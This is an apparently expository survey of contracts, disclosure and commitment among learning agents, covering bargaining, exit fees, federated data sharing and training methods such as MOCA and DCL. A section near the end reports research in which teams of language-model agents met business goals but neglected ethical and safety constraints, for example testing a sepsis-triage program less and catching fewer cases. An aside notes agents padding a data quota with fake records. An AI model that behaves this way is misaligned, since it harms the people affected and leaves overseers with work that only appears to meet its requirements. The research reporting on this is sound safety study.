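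Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2. If country 2 is strong with probability 0.6, country 1 has two sensible offers. Either type would accept 0.6, which leaves country 1 with 0.4. Only a weak country 2 would accept 0.2, which leaves country 1 with 0.8. A strong one would fight, and country 1 expects 0.2 from that war, so offering 0.2 gives it 0.44 on average. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 goes to war, which wastes 0.2 in total.

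Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength. Claiming to be strong would not be enough, because a weak country would claim the same. But the inspectors would also find a weak point, which country 1 could then attack. If country 2 lost another 0.2 in that attack, disclosure would leave it with 0.4, so it would rather fight.

Conditional disclosure solves this by letting country 2 admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack and to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, each 0.1 more than they would get from war. A weak country 2 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2, and country 1's average payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.46.

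In the general version, each agent submits a "device" that reads the other agents' devices and then determines what its agent discloses and how it acts. The device reveals its agent's private information only to agents that submitted the agreed devices. If all the devices match, the agents carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits something else, the others punish it and tell it nothing, because the punishment may fail if it learns their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible payoffs can occur in equilibrium, provided each agent gets at least what it could secure under such punishment. These include every efficient outcome but also many inefficient ones, so the agents still have to settle on a good plan.

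A device that cooperates only with exact copies of the agreed devices would reject a harmless variant. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design programs that simulate one another to check whether the others would disclose and do their part. To prevent endless simulation, a shared random signal makes all the programs skip this check together with a small probability $\epsilon$. An agent can exploit the skipped checks to gain at most $(1-\epsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when $\epsilon = 0.01$.

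All this assumes that agents can read each other's code, confirm that the code controls their behaviour and verify what they disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is this transparent. Sharing the code might also reveal the private information it is supposed to protect. They suggest keeping the code and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that outputs only the agreed disclosures and actions. Zhu and colleagues consider it impractical to require agents to reveal source code, so their agents reveal only proposed actions.

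*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version, points out that country 2 would need no conditions if it could prove its strength without exposing its weak point. A strong country would do so at once, so country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness. This kind of proof is often harder for learning agents, because sharing all the parameters of a neural network may expose weaknesses along with the facts that the receiver needs.

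### What disclosure and offers give away

An agent with no weak point can still lose by sharing information. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study a buyer that can prove how much it values a good before the seller sets a price. If the buyer reveals its exact value, the seller charges that amount and the buyer gains nothing.

A vaguer disclosure can help both sides. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the seller has no costs. Without disclosure, the seller charges 0.5, the buyer gains 0.125 on average and the seller earns 0.25 on average. If buyers with values below 0.5 can prove that and nothing more, the seller charges them 0.25 and still charges everyone else 0.5. The buyer's average gain rises to about 0.156 and the seller's average revenue to about 0.313, because buyers with values between 0.25 and 0.5 now buy.

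An offer can also leak the information it is meant to sell. Suppose the sender in the earlier example charges 0.1 for its report when the state is A and 0.2 when it is B. The receiver can infer the state from the price and refuse to pay. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) shows that the seller can earn as much with one message from each side and a single payment as with any other scheme if the buyer cannot walk away, or if the two sides' private information is independent. Otherwise, the seller may need to release the information in parts and collect a payment for each. A reward share avoids the leak because its size does not depend on the state. The receiver also avoids paying in advance for a report that might be worthless.

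### When disclosure does as well as commitment

Commitments are hard to enforce, so it matters whether voluntary disclosure could earn the sender as much. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a sender that cares only about the receiver's action, where the receiver has finitely many actions. They show that disclosure can match commitment if and only if one of the sender's best committed rules leads to a single action in each state and gives the sender, in every state, at least as much as proving that state would.

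The example with states A and B fails the first test, because the best committed rule makes the receiver pick A in only three sevenths of the cases where the state is B. Finer evidence would change this. Suppose there are ten equally likely cases, three in A and seven in B, and the sender can prove any true statement about them. It could then disclose "this is one of the three A cases or the first three B cases" whenever that is true. The receiver would find both states equally likely and could pick A, which would happen 60% of the time and earn the sender 0.12. The finer evidence would thus reduce the receiver's reward from 1 to 0.7, although an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything would still exist.

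The second test can fail too, though the loss may be small. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), a seller earns 1 from selling a product with an add-on and $p$ from selling the product alone. Product quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the bundle if expected quality is at least 0.75, and the product alone if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.75. Disclosure matches commitment when $p$ is 0 or 0.5. When $p$ is 0.6, the seller would sell some products with quality between 0.75 and 0.83 without the add-on under the best committed rule. But a seller with such a product would rather prove its quality and sell the bundle. The seller earns 0.6125 on average with commitment and at most about 0.609 with disclosure.

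Ali and colleagues prove a broader result for agents who, like the buyer, never gain by revealing everything. Under two further conditions, disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any pair of payoffs that a committed rule could produce. Some of these pairs are bad for the sender. In their insurance example, customers who are able to disclose their risks can end up worse off than if they could not.

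Even a publicly committed rule can fail if the sender can collect more evidence in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender that commits to one experiment but can secretly run others and report only the results it likes. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by selectively reporting results after its best committed experiment, no equilibrium gives the sender its full commitment payoff. An information contract between learning agents may therefore need to cover which observations the sender makes as well as what it reports.

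### Shared training data

When agents pool experience to train a shared model, they may have no reason to lie but still contribute too little. Suppose a model trained on $n$ records costs its user $100/n$ in lost reward, and each record costs 0.01 to collect. An agent on its own minimises

$$\frac{100}{n} + 0.01n,$$

so it collects 100 records, at a total cost of 2.

If ten such agents pool their records and all use the resulting model, together they collect only 100 records, as many as one would have collected alone, because an agent that adds another saves no more than the record costs. Sharing the work lowers the average cost to 1.1, but their models are no better, and some agents may contribute nothing. The group's total cost would be lowest with about 316 records, at roughly 0.63 per agent.

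Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) analyse this problem in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, participants train a common model without handing over their raw data. They find that giving everyone the full model can lead to severe free-riding, and propose giving each agent a model whose accuracy depends on its contribution. This requires no payments. In the example above, a contract could give the shared model only to agents that contribute at least 32 records. An agent that refused would have to rely on its own data, at a cost of 2 instead of 0.63, so each agent would contribute if it expected the others to.

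If the agents shared all rewards and collection costs equally, 316 records would also be the best total for each agent. A quota is simpler, but it rewards the number of records, not their usefulness. A learning agent could meet it with copies or invented records, so the contract would also need a test of whether each contribution improves the model.

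## Agreements to divide work

Agents can gain by dividing work when one of them is better placed, better equipped or less busy than another. They first have to find out who should do what. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described a procedure for this, and later work on contracts between agents started from it.

### The contract net

Smith's procedure is for a network of computers, called nodes, that solve a problem together without central control. In the main example, the network maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, and others can process signals but have no sensors. The node that needs a task done is its manager, and the node that does it is the contractor. A node can manage one task while working as the contractor for another.

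1. **Announcement.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the requirements for bidders, the information it wants in a bid and a deadline. In the example, it asks for nodes in its area that have sensors.
2. **Bids.** Each eligible node ranks the announcements it has received, here by its distance from the manager. When it is idle, it can bid on the one it ranks highest, giving its position and a list of its sensors. The bid is binding.
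3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and can award the task as soon as a satisfactory one arrives. In the example, it picks several bidders that together cover its area and tells each which sensors to use.
4. **Report.** The contractor sends its results when it finishes, or in stages if the manager wants them that way.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too. If nobody bids, the manager can ask the nodes whether they are busy, ineligible or prefer other tasks. It can then wait or relax its requirements.

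The messages contain no price. The manager can also cancel a contract at any time, and the contractor gets nothing for work already done. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) note in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that this was possible only because the nodes were not self-interested.

### Bidders with their own interests

In *An overview of incentive contracting*, Kraus (1996) points out that the contract net assumes bidders report their abilities truthfully and do their best once chosen. Self-interested agents need a reason to do either.

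Suppose a harvester and a cleaner, as in Cleanup, get 1 each without a deal. If the cleaner cleans, the harvester gets 6 and the cleaner gets 0. Any payment between 1 and 5 from the harvester to the cleaner then benefits both, and the surplus is 4.

Kraus describes one way to set the payment, used in a version of the contract net for delivery companies. The manager announces the most it will pay, the contractor bids a price, and the payment is halfway between the two. Suppose the cleaner gives up 1 by cleaning. If the harvester announces 5 and the cleaner bids 1, the payment is 3. But the cleaner could get 4 by bidding 3, so the rule rewards it for overstating what it gives up.

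With two or more bidders, the manager can instead hire the lowest bidder and pay it the second-lowest bid. If a rival bids 2, the cleaner gets 2 whether it bids 1 or 1.9, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its cost. If it bid more than 2, it would lose a job that pays more than that cost. This works only while the bidders compete, and agents that meet often might learn to raise their bids together.

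### Paying for hidden effort

After awarding the contract, the manager may be unable to see how hard the contractor works. If the result depends only on effort, the manager can refuse to pay for a poor result. But luck often matters too. In one of Kraus's examples, one robot hires another to collect rubbish. The contractor can make a low effort, which costs it 1, or a high effort, which costs it 2. It could get 1 by doing something else. The rubbish is worth either 8 or 10 to the manager, and the chance of 10 is one quarter with low effort and seven eighths with high effort.

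A flat payment gives the contractor no reason to try harder. If the manager uses one, it does best to pay 2 and accept low effort, which leaves it with 6.5 on average. In Kraus's solution, the manager pays 1.25 when the rubbish is worth 8 and 3.25 when it is worth 10. After its costs, the contractor then gets 1 on average with high effort and 0.75 with low effort. The manager keeps 6.75 in either case, so in effect the contractor buys the job for 6.75 and keeps the rest of the rubbish's value.

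This puts all the risk on the contractor. An agent that cares only about its average reward, as most reinforcement learners do, doesn't mind the risk. Kraus reports that monitoring such a contractor brings no further gain. A contractor that dislikes risk would want extra pay for bearing it, so even imperfect monitoring can be worthwhile.

Luck still slows learning. High effort earns the contractor only 0.25 more on average, while each payment can vary by 2. The contractor would need to do about 76 jobs at each level of effort before the expected difference in earnings was twice its standard error. If the contractor can pay a charge, the manager could instead pay 3.5 for a good result and charge 0.5 for a poor one. This costs the manager the same on average when the contractor makes a high effort, but it raises the expected difference in earnings to 1.5, so about nine jobs at each level are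 enough.

### Exit fees

Suppose the harvester has hired the cleaner for 3, and another agent then offers the cleaner work worth $v$ to it. If the cleaner leaves, the harvester gets only 1, so their combined payoff changes from 6 to $1 + v$. Leaving raises welfare only if $v$ is more than 5. A contract that didn't allow the cleaner to leave would keep it working for the harvester even if $v$ were 8. If the cleaner could leave without penalty, it would accept an offer of 4, gaining 1 while the harvester lost 2.

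An exit fee of 2, paid to the harvester, prevents both mistakes. The cleaner leaves only when $v - 2$ is more than 3, that is, when $v$ is more than 5. The harvester then gets 1 from its own work and 2 from the fee, as much as if the cleaner had stayed. The fee works because it equals the harvester's loss when the cleaner leaves, which is $5 - p$ for a payment of $p$.

The table shows the average results if the cleaner has a 10% chance of an offer worth 4, a 10% chance of one worth 8 and an 80% chance of no offer.

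| Contract | Harvester | Cleaner | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Free exit | 2.6 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Exit fee of 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 |

Contracts of this kind are called levelled commitment contracts, because the size of the fee sets how strongly they bind. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) showed that these contracts can make both sides better off than a fully binding contract. A contract could instead list the offers that release the cleaner, but the harvester would then have to check that an offer was real. With a fee, the cleaner can decide whether to leave based on what it knows, without anyone having to check the offer.

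Exit fees can make a deal possible where no binding contract would work. Suppose the cleaner has a 50% chance of an offer worth 10. Without a contract it expects 5.5, but the harvester can pay at most 5. With a payment of 4 and an exit fee of 1, the cleaner expects 6.5 and the harvester gets 2.

A contract with exit fees can benefit both sides when no binding contract would. Sandholm and Lesser prove in their 2001 paper that this can happen even when both sides may get better offers. In their example, the buyer could get the work done without the contract for between 0 and 100, and the seller could earn between 0 and 110 elsewhere, with all values equally likely. The buyer would accept a binding price of at most 50 and the seller one of at least 55, so no binding price suits both. If the price is instead 52.5 and either side can leave by paying a fee, 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller,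 the buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to 45.8 and the seller's expected income rises from 55 to 61.7.

These figures account for strategic behaviour. Each side would like the other to leave first and pay the fee. If the seller knew the buyer would stay, it would leave for any offer above 72.5. In equilibrium, it leaves only for offers above about 87. Some contracts therefore survive when ending them would be better overall, but both sides still expect to gain from signing.

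When agents learn, a fee can also become outdated. Suppose the harvester learns to pick faster and now gets 9 when the water is clean. It would lose 5 if the cleaner left, but the fee is still 2. The cleaner would leave for an offer of 5.5, and welfare would fall from 9 to 6.5. *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011) considers agents that negotiate the fee themselves. Learners might have to do this repeatedly.

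### Specialists at renewal

Learning also changes the agents' outside options. The cleaner can get a payoff of 1 without a contract only if it can still pick apples. A neural network that only cleans for a long time may lose that skill, because training on one task can overwrite what it learned for another.

Suppose the cleaner's outside option has fallen to 0 by the time the contract ends. If the harvester can make a final offer, it now has to pay only slightly more than 0 instead of slightly more than 1. Even if they split the surplus equally, the payment falls from 3 to 2.5. This is the hold-up problem again, with the cleaner's specialisation as the investment.

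A cleaner that foresees this might refuse to specialise. Suppose the agents could take turns at the two jobs. Both would stay skilled, but they would produce only 5 per contract period, or 2.5 each. Over two periods, the cleaner would get 5 by taking turns but little more than 3 by specialising, because it would get almost nothing in the second period. It would therefore take turns, even though specialising would raise total welfare from 10 to 12. Fixing the payment for both periods at the start would solve this. A learner that only follows its current reward would not anticipate the problem, and would specialise for as long as the pay was good.

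The harvester can also depend on the cleaner. If it gets nothing without a cleaner and no other agent can clean, a cleaner that makes the final offer can demand almost 6. An agent's bargaining power thus depends on both what it could earn alone and how easily the other side can replace it.

The full-time cleaner in the Cleanup experiment by Willis and colleagues was a specialist of this kind. The researchers set the reward shares, so the other agents could not exploit its dependence. Researchers could measure hold-up by letting the agents renegotiate the shares after training and comparing the specialist's reward with that of an agent that had kept both skills.

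### Learning to form alliances and teams

So far each agent has had an obvious partner. Hughes and colleagues' 2020 work on alliances trained agents that also had to choose one. Their game Gifting has three players with five chips each. On its turn, a player either gives one of its own chips to another player or discards it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a reward of 1, and players that tie share it. A gift helps a rival, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to discard every chip and get 1/3. But two players that exchange chips can beat the third and get 1/2 each.

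Ordinary learners ended up discarding everything. When the researchers replaced one learner with a bot that copied another player's moves, the copied player learned to give the bot chips. Learners could therefore adapt to a reliable partner, but they did not become reliable on their own.

Making matching offers binding solved this problem. When two of the three players could make such contracts, they consistently tied for first place and the third got nothing. When all three could, they kept competing for partners and their rewards remained unstable. Players that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

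Agents found it harder to learn the version with a fine for breach. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random and often fails to do what it promised. It therefore learns that signing leads to fines, and stops signing before it can keep a promise. Hughes and colleagues addressed this by often making two agents propose the same randomly chosen contract. The agents first learned to sign agreements *not* to give each other chips, and only later agreements to exchange them. They gave fewer chips than agents under binding contracts, probably because they sometimes broke their promises.

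The total reward in Gifting is always 1, so an alliance can gain only at the third player's expense. The contract benefits everyone who signs it but leaves welfare unchanged.

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020), agents also have to agree on how to divide a team's reward. Each of five agents has a weight, and a team can do the task if its weights add up to at least 15. A randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, the game either goes to another round or, with some probability, ends with nobody getting anything.

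The researchers compared the outcomes with the Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair share. To calculate it here, imagine the agents joining a team one at a time in random order. An agent's share is the probability that its arrival makes the team strong enough. One of their boards has weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9:

| Weight | Share of total weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
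| 6 | 17% | 15% |
| 7 | 20% | 23% |
| 8 | 23% | 23% |
| 9 | 26% | 32% |

The agent with weight 5 gets little because it cannot form a strong enough team with any single partner. The agents with weights 7 and 8 get equal shares because they are equally useful to every possible team.

After 500,000 practice games, the agents' rewards closely matched the Shapley values. A trained agent won about 20% of the reward on average. A hand-written bot that asked for a share in proportion to its weight won 17.8% in the same position, and one that used Shapley values won 18.5%. But the team received its reward as soon as it agreed, so the experiment did not test whether its members would then do the work.

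### Responsibility in teams of language models

Recent experiments with language models do include the work itself, but the models share a goal and follow instructions, and they do not learn from a reward. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams achieved the business goals better but followed ethical standards less well. In the transcripts, agents concentrated on their own part of a task and overlooked constraints on the whole task.

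In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tried to fix it. In their main task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to \$1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test would have cost at least \$1,445 per patient. The researchers recorded the percentage of cases the program caught.

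Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point.

The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows the increase in the share of cases caught with each remedy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

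| Model | Single agent | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 60 | 79 | 54 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 16 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 7 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 | 11 |

A safety lead helped a great deal with some models and not at all with Opus 4.1. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy. Neither giving every programmer personal responsibility for safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. A higher score also has a drawback, because a program could catch every case by treating everyone, including people who don't need treatment.

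Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would deal with a problem when working alone leave it to others in a team. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix a problem they found. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

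This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers did not control which teams ran tests. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotations.

The second software task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, gave weaker support. Single agents scored 12 points higher on safety than teams. A safety lead alone closed less than 2 points of the gap, and the lead and document together closed about 8. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. In a consulting task, an ethics lead helped teams of Opus 4.1 agents score higher on ethics than a single agent.

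The manager's list of eight tasks is an incomplete contract. It covers every part of the program but makes no programmer responsible for checking that the parts work safely together. Naming a lead adds that task and gives one agent the authority to do it.

Selfish agents would have another reason to leave the checking to others. Suppose each of nine agents loses 3 if nobody notices a fault, and an agent that checks loses 1. An agent on its own would always check. If all nine follow the same policy, the equilibrium is for each to check about 13% of the time, so nobody checks in 29% of cases. Agents that learn separately could reach an arrangement where one does all the checking, but copies of a single policy cannot do that unless something distinguishes them, such as one being named the lead.

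## Training agents to propose, accept and carry out contracts

The welfare theorem for formal contracts assumes that agents already know what each contract is worth to them. Learning agents have to discover this by signing contracts, and their estimates depend on how well they and their partners play at the time.

### Why learners miss good contracts

Suppose the contract in the example game fines a lone defector 1.5, and A and B have just started training, so both cooperate half the time with or without the contract. Each gets 1.5 on average either way, so neither has a reason to sign. The same problem arises in any game, because payments that add up to zero cannot raise welfare until the agents act differently under the contract.

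A signing payment makes this problem worse. If A asks B to pay 0.8 on signing, B currently gets 0.7 by signing and 1.5 by refusing. Once both agents were fully trained, B would get 1.2 by signing and 1 by refusing, but B learns from its current rewards, so it learns to refuse. The agents then rarely play under a contract and never learn the behaviour that would make one worthwhile. Agents in the alliance experiments of Hughes and colleagues got stuck similarly, because they stopped signing contracts with fines before they had learned to keep promises.

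Larger groups get even less practice carrying out contracts. If seven responders each independently accept half the time and a single refusal voids the contract, only one proposal in 128 takes effect on average.

The value of refusing a contract also changes during training. In the example game, it falls from 1.5 to 1 as both agents learn to defect without a contract, so an agent that judged the contract early in training is relying on an outdated comparison. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, meaning that the average reward for the same action in the same situation changes over time. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that this average stays the same.

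### Practice before bargaining

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* deals with these problems by training agents to play under contracts before they learn to negotiate them. The method is called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, and has three steps:

1. **Practise.** The training program draws contracts at random and puts them into force without asking the agents. Each agent's policy receives the terms as an input and learns from the altered rewards. The agents also need practice without a contract, since that is how they will play after a refusal.
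2. **Freeze.** The program stops changing these policies.
3. **Negotiate.** The proposer learns which contract to offer, and the others learn whether to accept. Their rewards come from the frozen policies, which play under the contract if everyone accepts it and without one otherwise.

Suppose the contract space in the example game contains every fine from 0 to 3. After enough practice, the agents cooperate if the fine is above 1 and defect if it is below. When negotiation starts, a contract with a fine above 1 is therefore worth 2 to each agent, and refusing is worth 1. These values stay the same no matter how often the agents refuse. A good contract may still take effect only rarely at first, but when it does, the agents get its full benefit.

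The method borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents to pursue several goals whose relative importance can vary. In MOCA, each contract gives the agents a different goal. The drawback is that the agents also practise under contracts nobody would want. In this example, a third of the randomly drawn contracts have a fine below 1.

The agents also have to follow a common schedule, in which they accept imposed contracts during practice and then all freeze their policies before negotiating. A designer can arrange this for agents trained together, but agents trained separately would first have to agree to it. If the agents kept learning how to play after the freeze, a contract's value could change and their estimates of it could become outdated again.

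### Five environments

The paper tested MOCA with groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents in five environments, and ran each test five times. In every environment, the agents could negotiate only one number.

| Environment | What the number sets |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | How much a defector pays the others |
| Public goods game | How much an agent pays the others for contributing too little to a common pool |
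| Harvest | How much an agent pays the others for picking an apple with few others nearby |
| Cleanup | How much the others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes |
| Emergency merge | How much an ambulance pays the cars in front for letting it through |

The experiments compared MOCA with four other methods:

- In separate training, each agent learned from its own reward.
- In joint training, the agents learned to maximise their total reward.
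- In gifting, agents could give reward away at will.
- In ordinary contract training, agents learned to propose, accept and play all at the same time.

The comparison with ordinary contract training matters most here, because both methods use the same contracts and differ only in how the agents learn to use them.

MOCA generally did well, but it was not the best method in the public goods game or in Harvest with two agents. In Harvest, this is probably because two agents deplete the apples less than eight do, which leaves less for a contract to fix. Five runs are too few to establish small differences. The paper gives two different lengths of training for Harvest, Cleanup and the merge, 5 million and 10 million steps.

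In the 2024 journal version, Haupt and colleagues describe the same range of tests, from single-move games to simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. They also state that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the state. But a richer space is harder to search. A single fine from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.1, gives the agents 31 contracts to consider, while a separate choice of 31 payments for each of the game's four outcomes gives them 923,521. Haupt and colleagues therefore treat designing the contract space as a trade-off between including better contracts and making them easy to find.

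### Proposing, committing and acting

Zhu and colleagues train agents to agree on actions instead of payments. In their Markov commitment game, the agents propose actions, which become binding only if every agent votes to commit.

They compare this procedure with two older ones. In Renou's commitment games (2009), each agent can rule out some of its own actions in advance, whatever the others do. This helps in some games but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If A commits to cooperating, B still does better by defecting, and A gets 0 instead of 1. If A commits to defecting, both agents still defect, as they would have without the commitment.

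Kalai and colleagues (2010) let two agents, A and B, make their commitments depend on each other's. A can commit to cooperating if B makes the same commitment, which gives B a reason to make it. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but the commitments are circular because each refers to the other, and the agents have to reveal their commitment strategies to one another.

A Markov commitment game avoids this circularity by having the agents make their proposals before they vote. The proposals take effect on the sole condition that every agent commits. Agents also don't have to guess the same joint plan, which the alliance contracts of Hughes and colleagues require. If two agents with four actions each proposed joint plans at random, their plans would match only once in 16 tries on average.

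However, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it can when agents vote on payments, so the agents still have to learn to reach the better equilibrium.

### Learning what others will accept

Each agent has three policies, one for proposing, one for voting and one for acting when there is no agreement. The action policy learns only from steps where an agent refuses, because the environment carries out the proposals when they all agree. Agents that almost always agree therefore get little further practice at acting without an agreement.

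The proposal policy is harder to train, as the example game shows. Suppose B always proposes to cooperate, A always votes to commit, and both defect if there is no agreement. A proposes to cooperate with probability $p$. B commits with probability $g$ if A has proposed to cooperate, and with probability $h$ if A has proposed to defect. A's expected reward is

$$1 + pg + 2(1-p)h.$$

Its slope in $p$ is $g - 2h$. If B votes at random at first, $g$ and $h$ are both one half and the slope is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so A learns to propose defection. Meanwhile, B learns to refuse such offers, which lowers $h$ and eventually makes the slope positive. But by then A may propose cooperation so rarely that it takes a long time to learn to propose it again.

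Differentiable commitment learning (DCL), the training method of Zhu and colleagues, has two features intended to help with this. First, each agent's gradient also runs through the other agents' voting policies. A uses B's voting policy, or an estimate of it, to calculate how a small change in A's proposal would change B's vote. All-or-nothing votes have no useful slope, so DCL replaces them with a smooth approximation during training.

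Zhu and colleagues present this as a way to capture an indirect effect of proposals. But A's ordinary gradient already includes that effect on average, because A's rewards after each kind of proposal depend on how B votes. The extra terms may still help by giving A a clearer signal and more reason to make acceptable proposals. They are computed with B's current voting policy held fixed, so they don't include how A's proposals would change what B learns. An agent would need to calculate that change to exploit another's learning deliberately.

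The agents also estimate the value of joint actions, such as everyone cooperating, instead of treating the others as part of the environment. In a one-move game, that value doesn't change as the others learn, but in longer games it still depends on how everyone will act later.

DCL's other feature is a constraint that favours mutually beneficial proposals. On average, proposals must give every agent at least as much as it would get by acting without an agreement. During training, an agent's proposal policy receives a penalty whenever any agent would fall short. The penalty is the shortfall multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

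In the example, if A proposes to defect while B proposes to cooperate, B would get 0 instead of 1. The expected penalty is therefore $\lambda(1-p)$, and the slope of A's training objective becomes

$$g - 2h + \lambda.$$

While B still votes at random, any $\lambda$ above one half makes A learn to propose cooperation from the start.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the constraint doesn't sacrifice an agent's interests, because the agent can still refuse any proposal. But A's proposal policy no longer learns only from A's own reward, because it is also penalized for offers that would harm B. A can still bargain hard, since an offer that leaves B only slightly better off incurs no penalty.

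In the centralised version of DCL, agents have access to one another's policies. In the decentralised version, each agent estimates the others' policies and values from what it observes. It must still see the others' rewards, which it uses to estimate what an agreement is worth to each partner. Two companies' trading agents, for example, would probably not share their rewards.

### What the agents learned to agree on

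Zhu and colleagues first ran each method ten times on the example game, with 3 subtracted from every payoff. DCL agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, which gave them the best possible total of −2. The decentralised version also reached this total, though its results fluctuated more during training. When there was no agreement, the agents defected.

The agents were still selfish in how they voted after training. They accepted mutual cooperation and refused to cooperate with a partner that proposed to defect, but they also accepted deals in which they would defect while the partner cooperated. Each agent's own veto protects it from being exploited in this way.

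In the second test, two agents moved along a line of four squares for 16 steps, starting from opposite ends. At every step, an agent gained 1 for each square it was away from its own end, and the other agent lost 2. Only DCL agents learned to stay back.

In a third game, no single-step agreement could benefit both agents. At each step, one agent could lose 1 so that the other gained 2, but neither would agree to take the loss. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the agents commit to several steps at once. The agents learned to take turns, which gave each a net gain of 1 every two steps.

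Zhu and colleagues also tested DCL with the constraint in a public goods game. Each agent can contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Contributing 1 returns only $1.5/n$ to the contributor in a group of $n$, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. The table shows averages over five runs. The agreement rate is the share of joint proposals that the agents accepted. The fourth column follows from the rules of the game.

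| Agents | Agreement rate | Welfare | Welfare if all contributed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 0.994 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 0.991 | 3.659 | 5.0 | 32 hours |

As groups grew, the agents kept agreeing at a stable rate, but on worse deals. Welfare was only 80% of the maximum with five agents and 73% with ten. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well to larger groups, but they base this on the agreement rate rather than on welfare.

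Judging by the figures, some agents seem to have been free-riding with everyone's consent. If four of five agents contribute, each contributor gains 0.2, the free-rider gains 1.2 and welfare is 2, almost exactly the measured value. The contributors accept because they would gain nothing if they refused. They would not accept a second free-rider, since each would then lose 0.1. With ten agents, contributors gain only if at least seven contribute, and the measured welfare corresponds to about 7.3 contributors. With three agents, a single free-rider would leave the others with no gain, and nearly everyone contributed in those runs. The constraint cannot prevent this free-riding, because everyone still does better than without an agreement.

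### A mediator that looks after everyone

Zhu and colleagues also compared DCL with mediated learning, a method from Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) that adds a mediator that learns to maximise welfare. The other agents remain selfish and can choose whether to follow it. In the example game, a mediator could cooperate on behalf of A and B if both handed over their decisions, and defect on behalf of an agent if only that agent did so. It would then be an equilibrium for both to hand over their decisions, because an agent that stayed out would face a defector.

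In the prisoner's dilemma test, an unconstrained mediator gave the second-best results, behind DCL. A version with constraints meant to make following it worthwhile for each agent did not settle on either cooperation or defection. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the selfish agents treated one another as part of the environment, which made their value estimates inaccurate, and because the weight on the constraints kept changing during training.

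### Why MOCA failed in the 2025 comparison

MOCA learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma in its original paper, and Christoffersen's *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* (2024) reports the same for this approach. But when Zhu and colleagues ran MOCA on the prisoner's dilemma using Christoffersen's published code, it fell into mutual defection after a few rounds of training, as agents without contracts did. They argue that MOCA could not find an acceptable contract without a specific contract space and hand-made rules.

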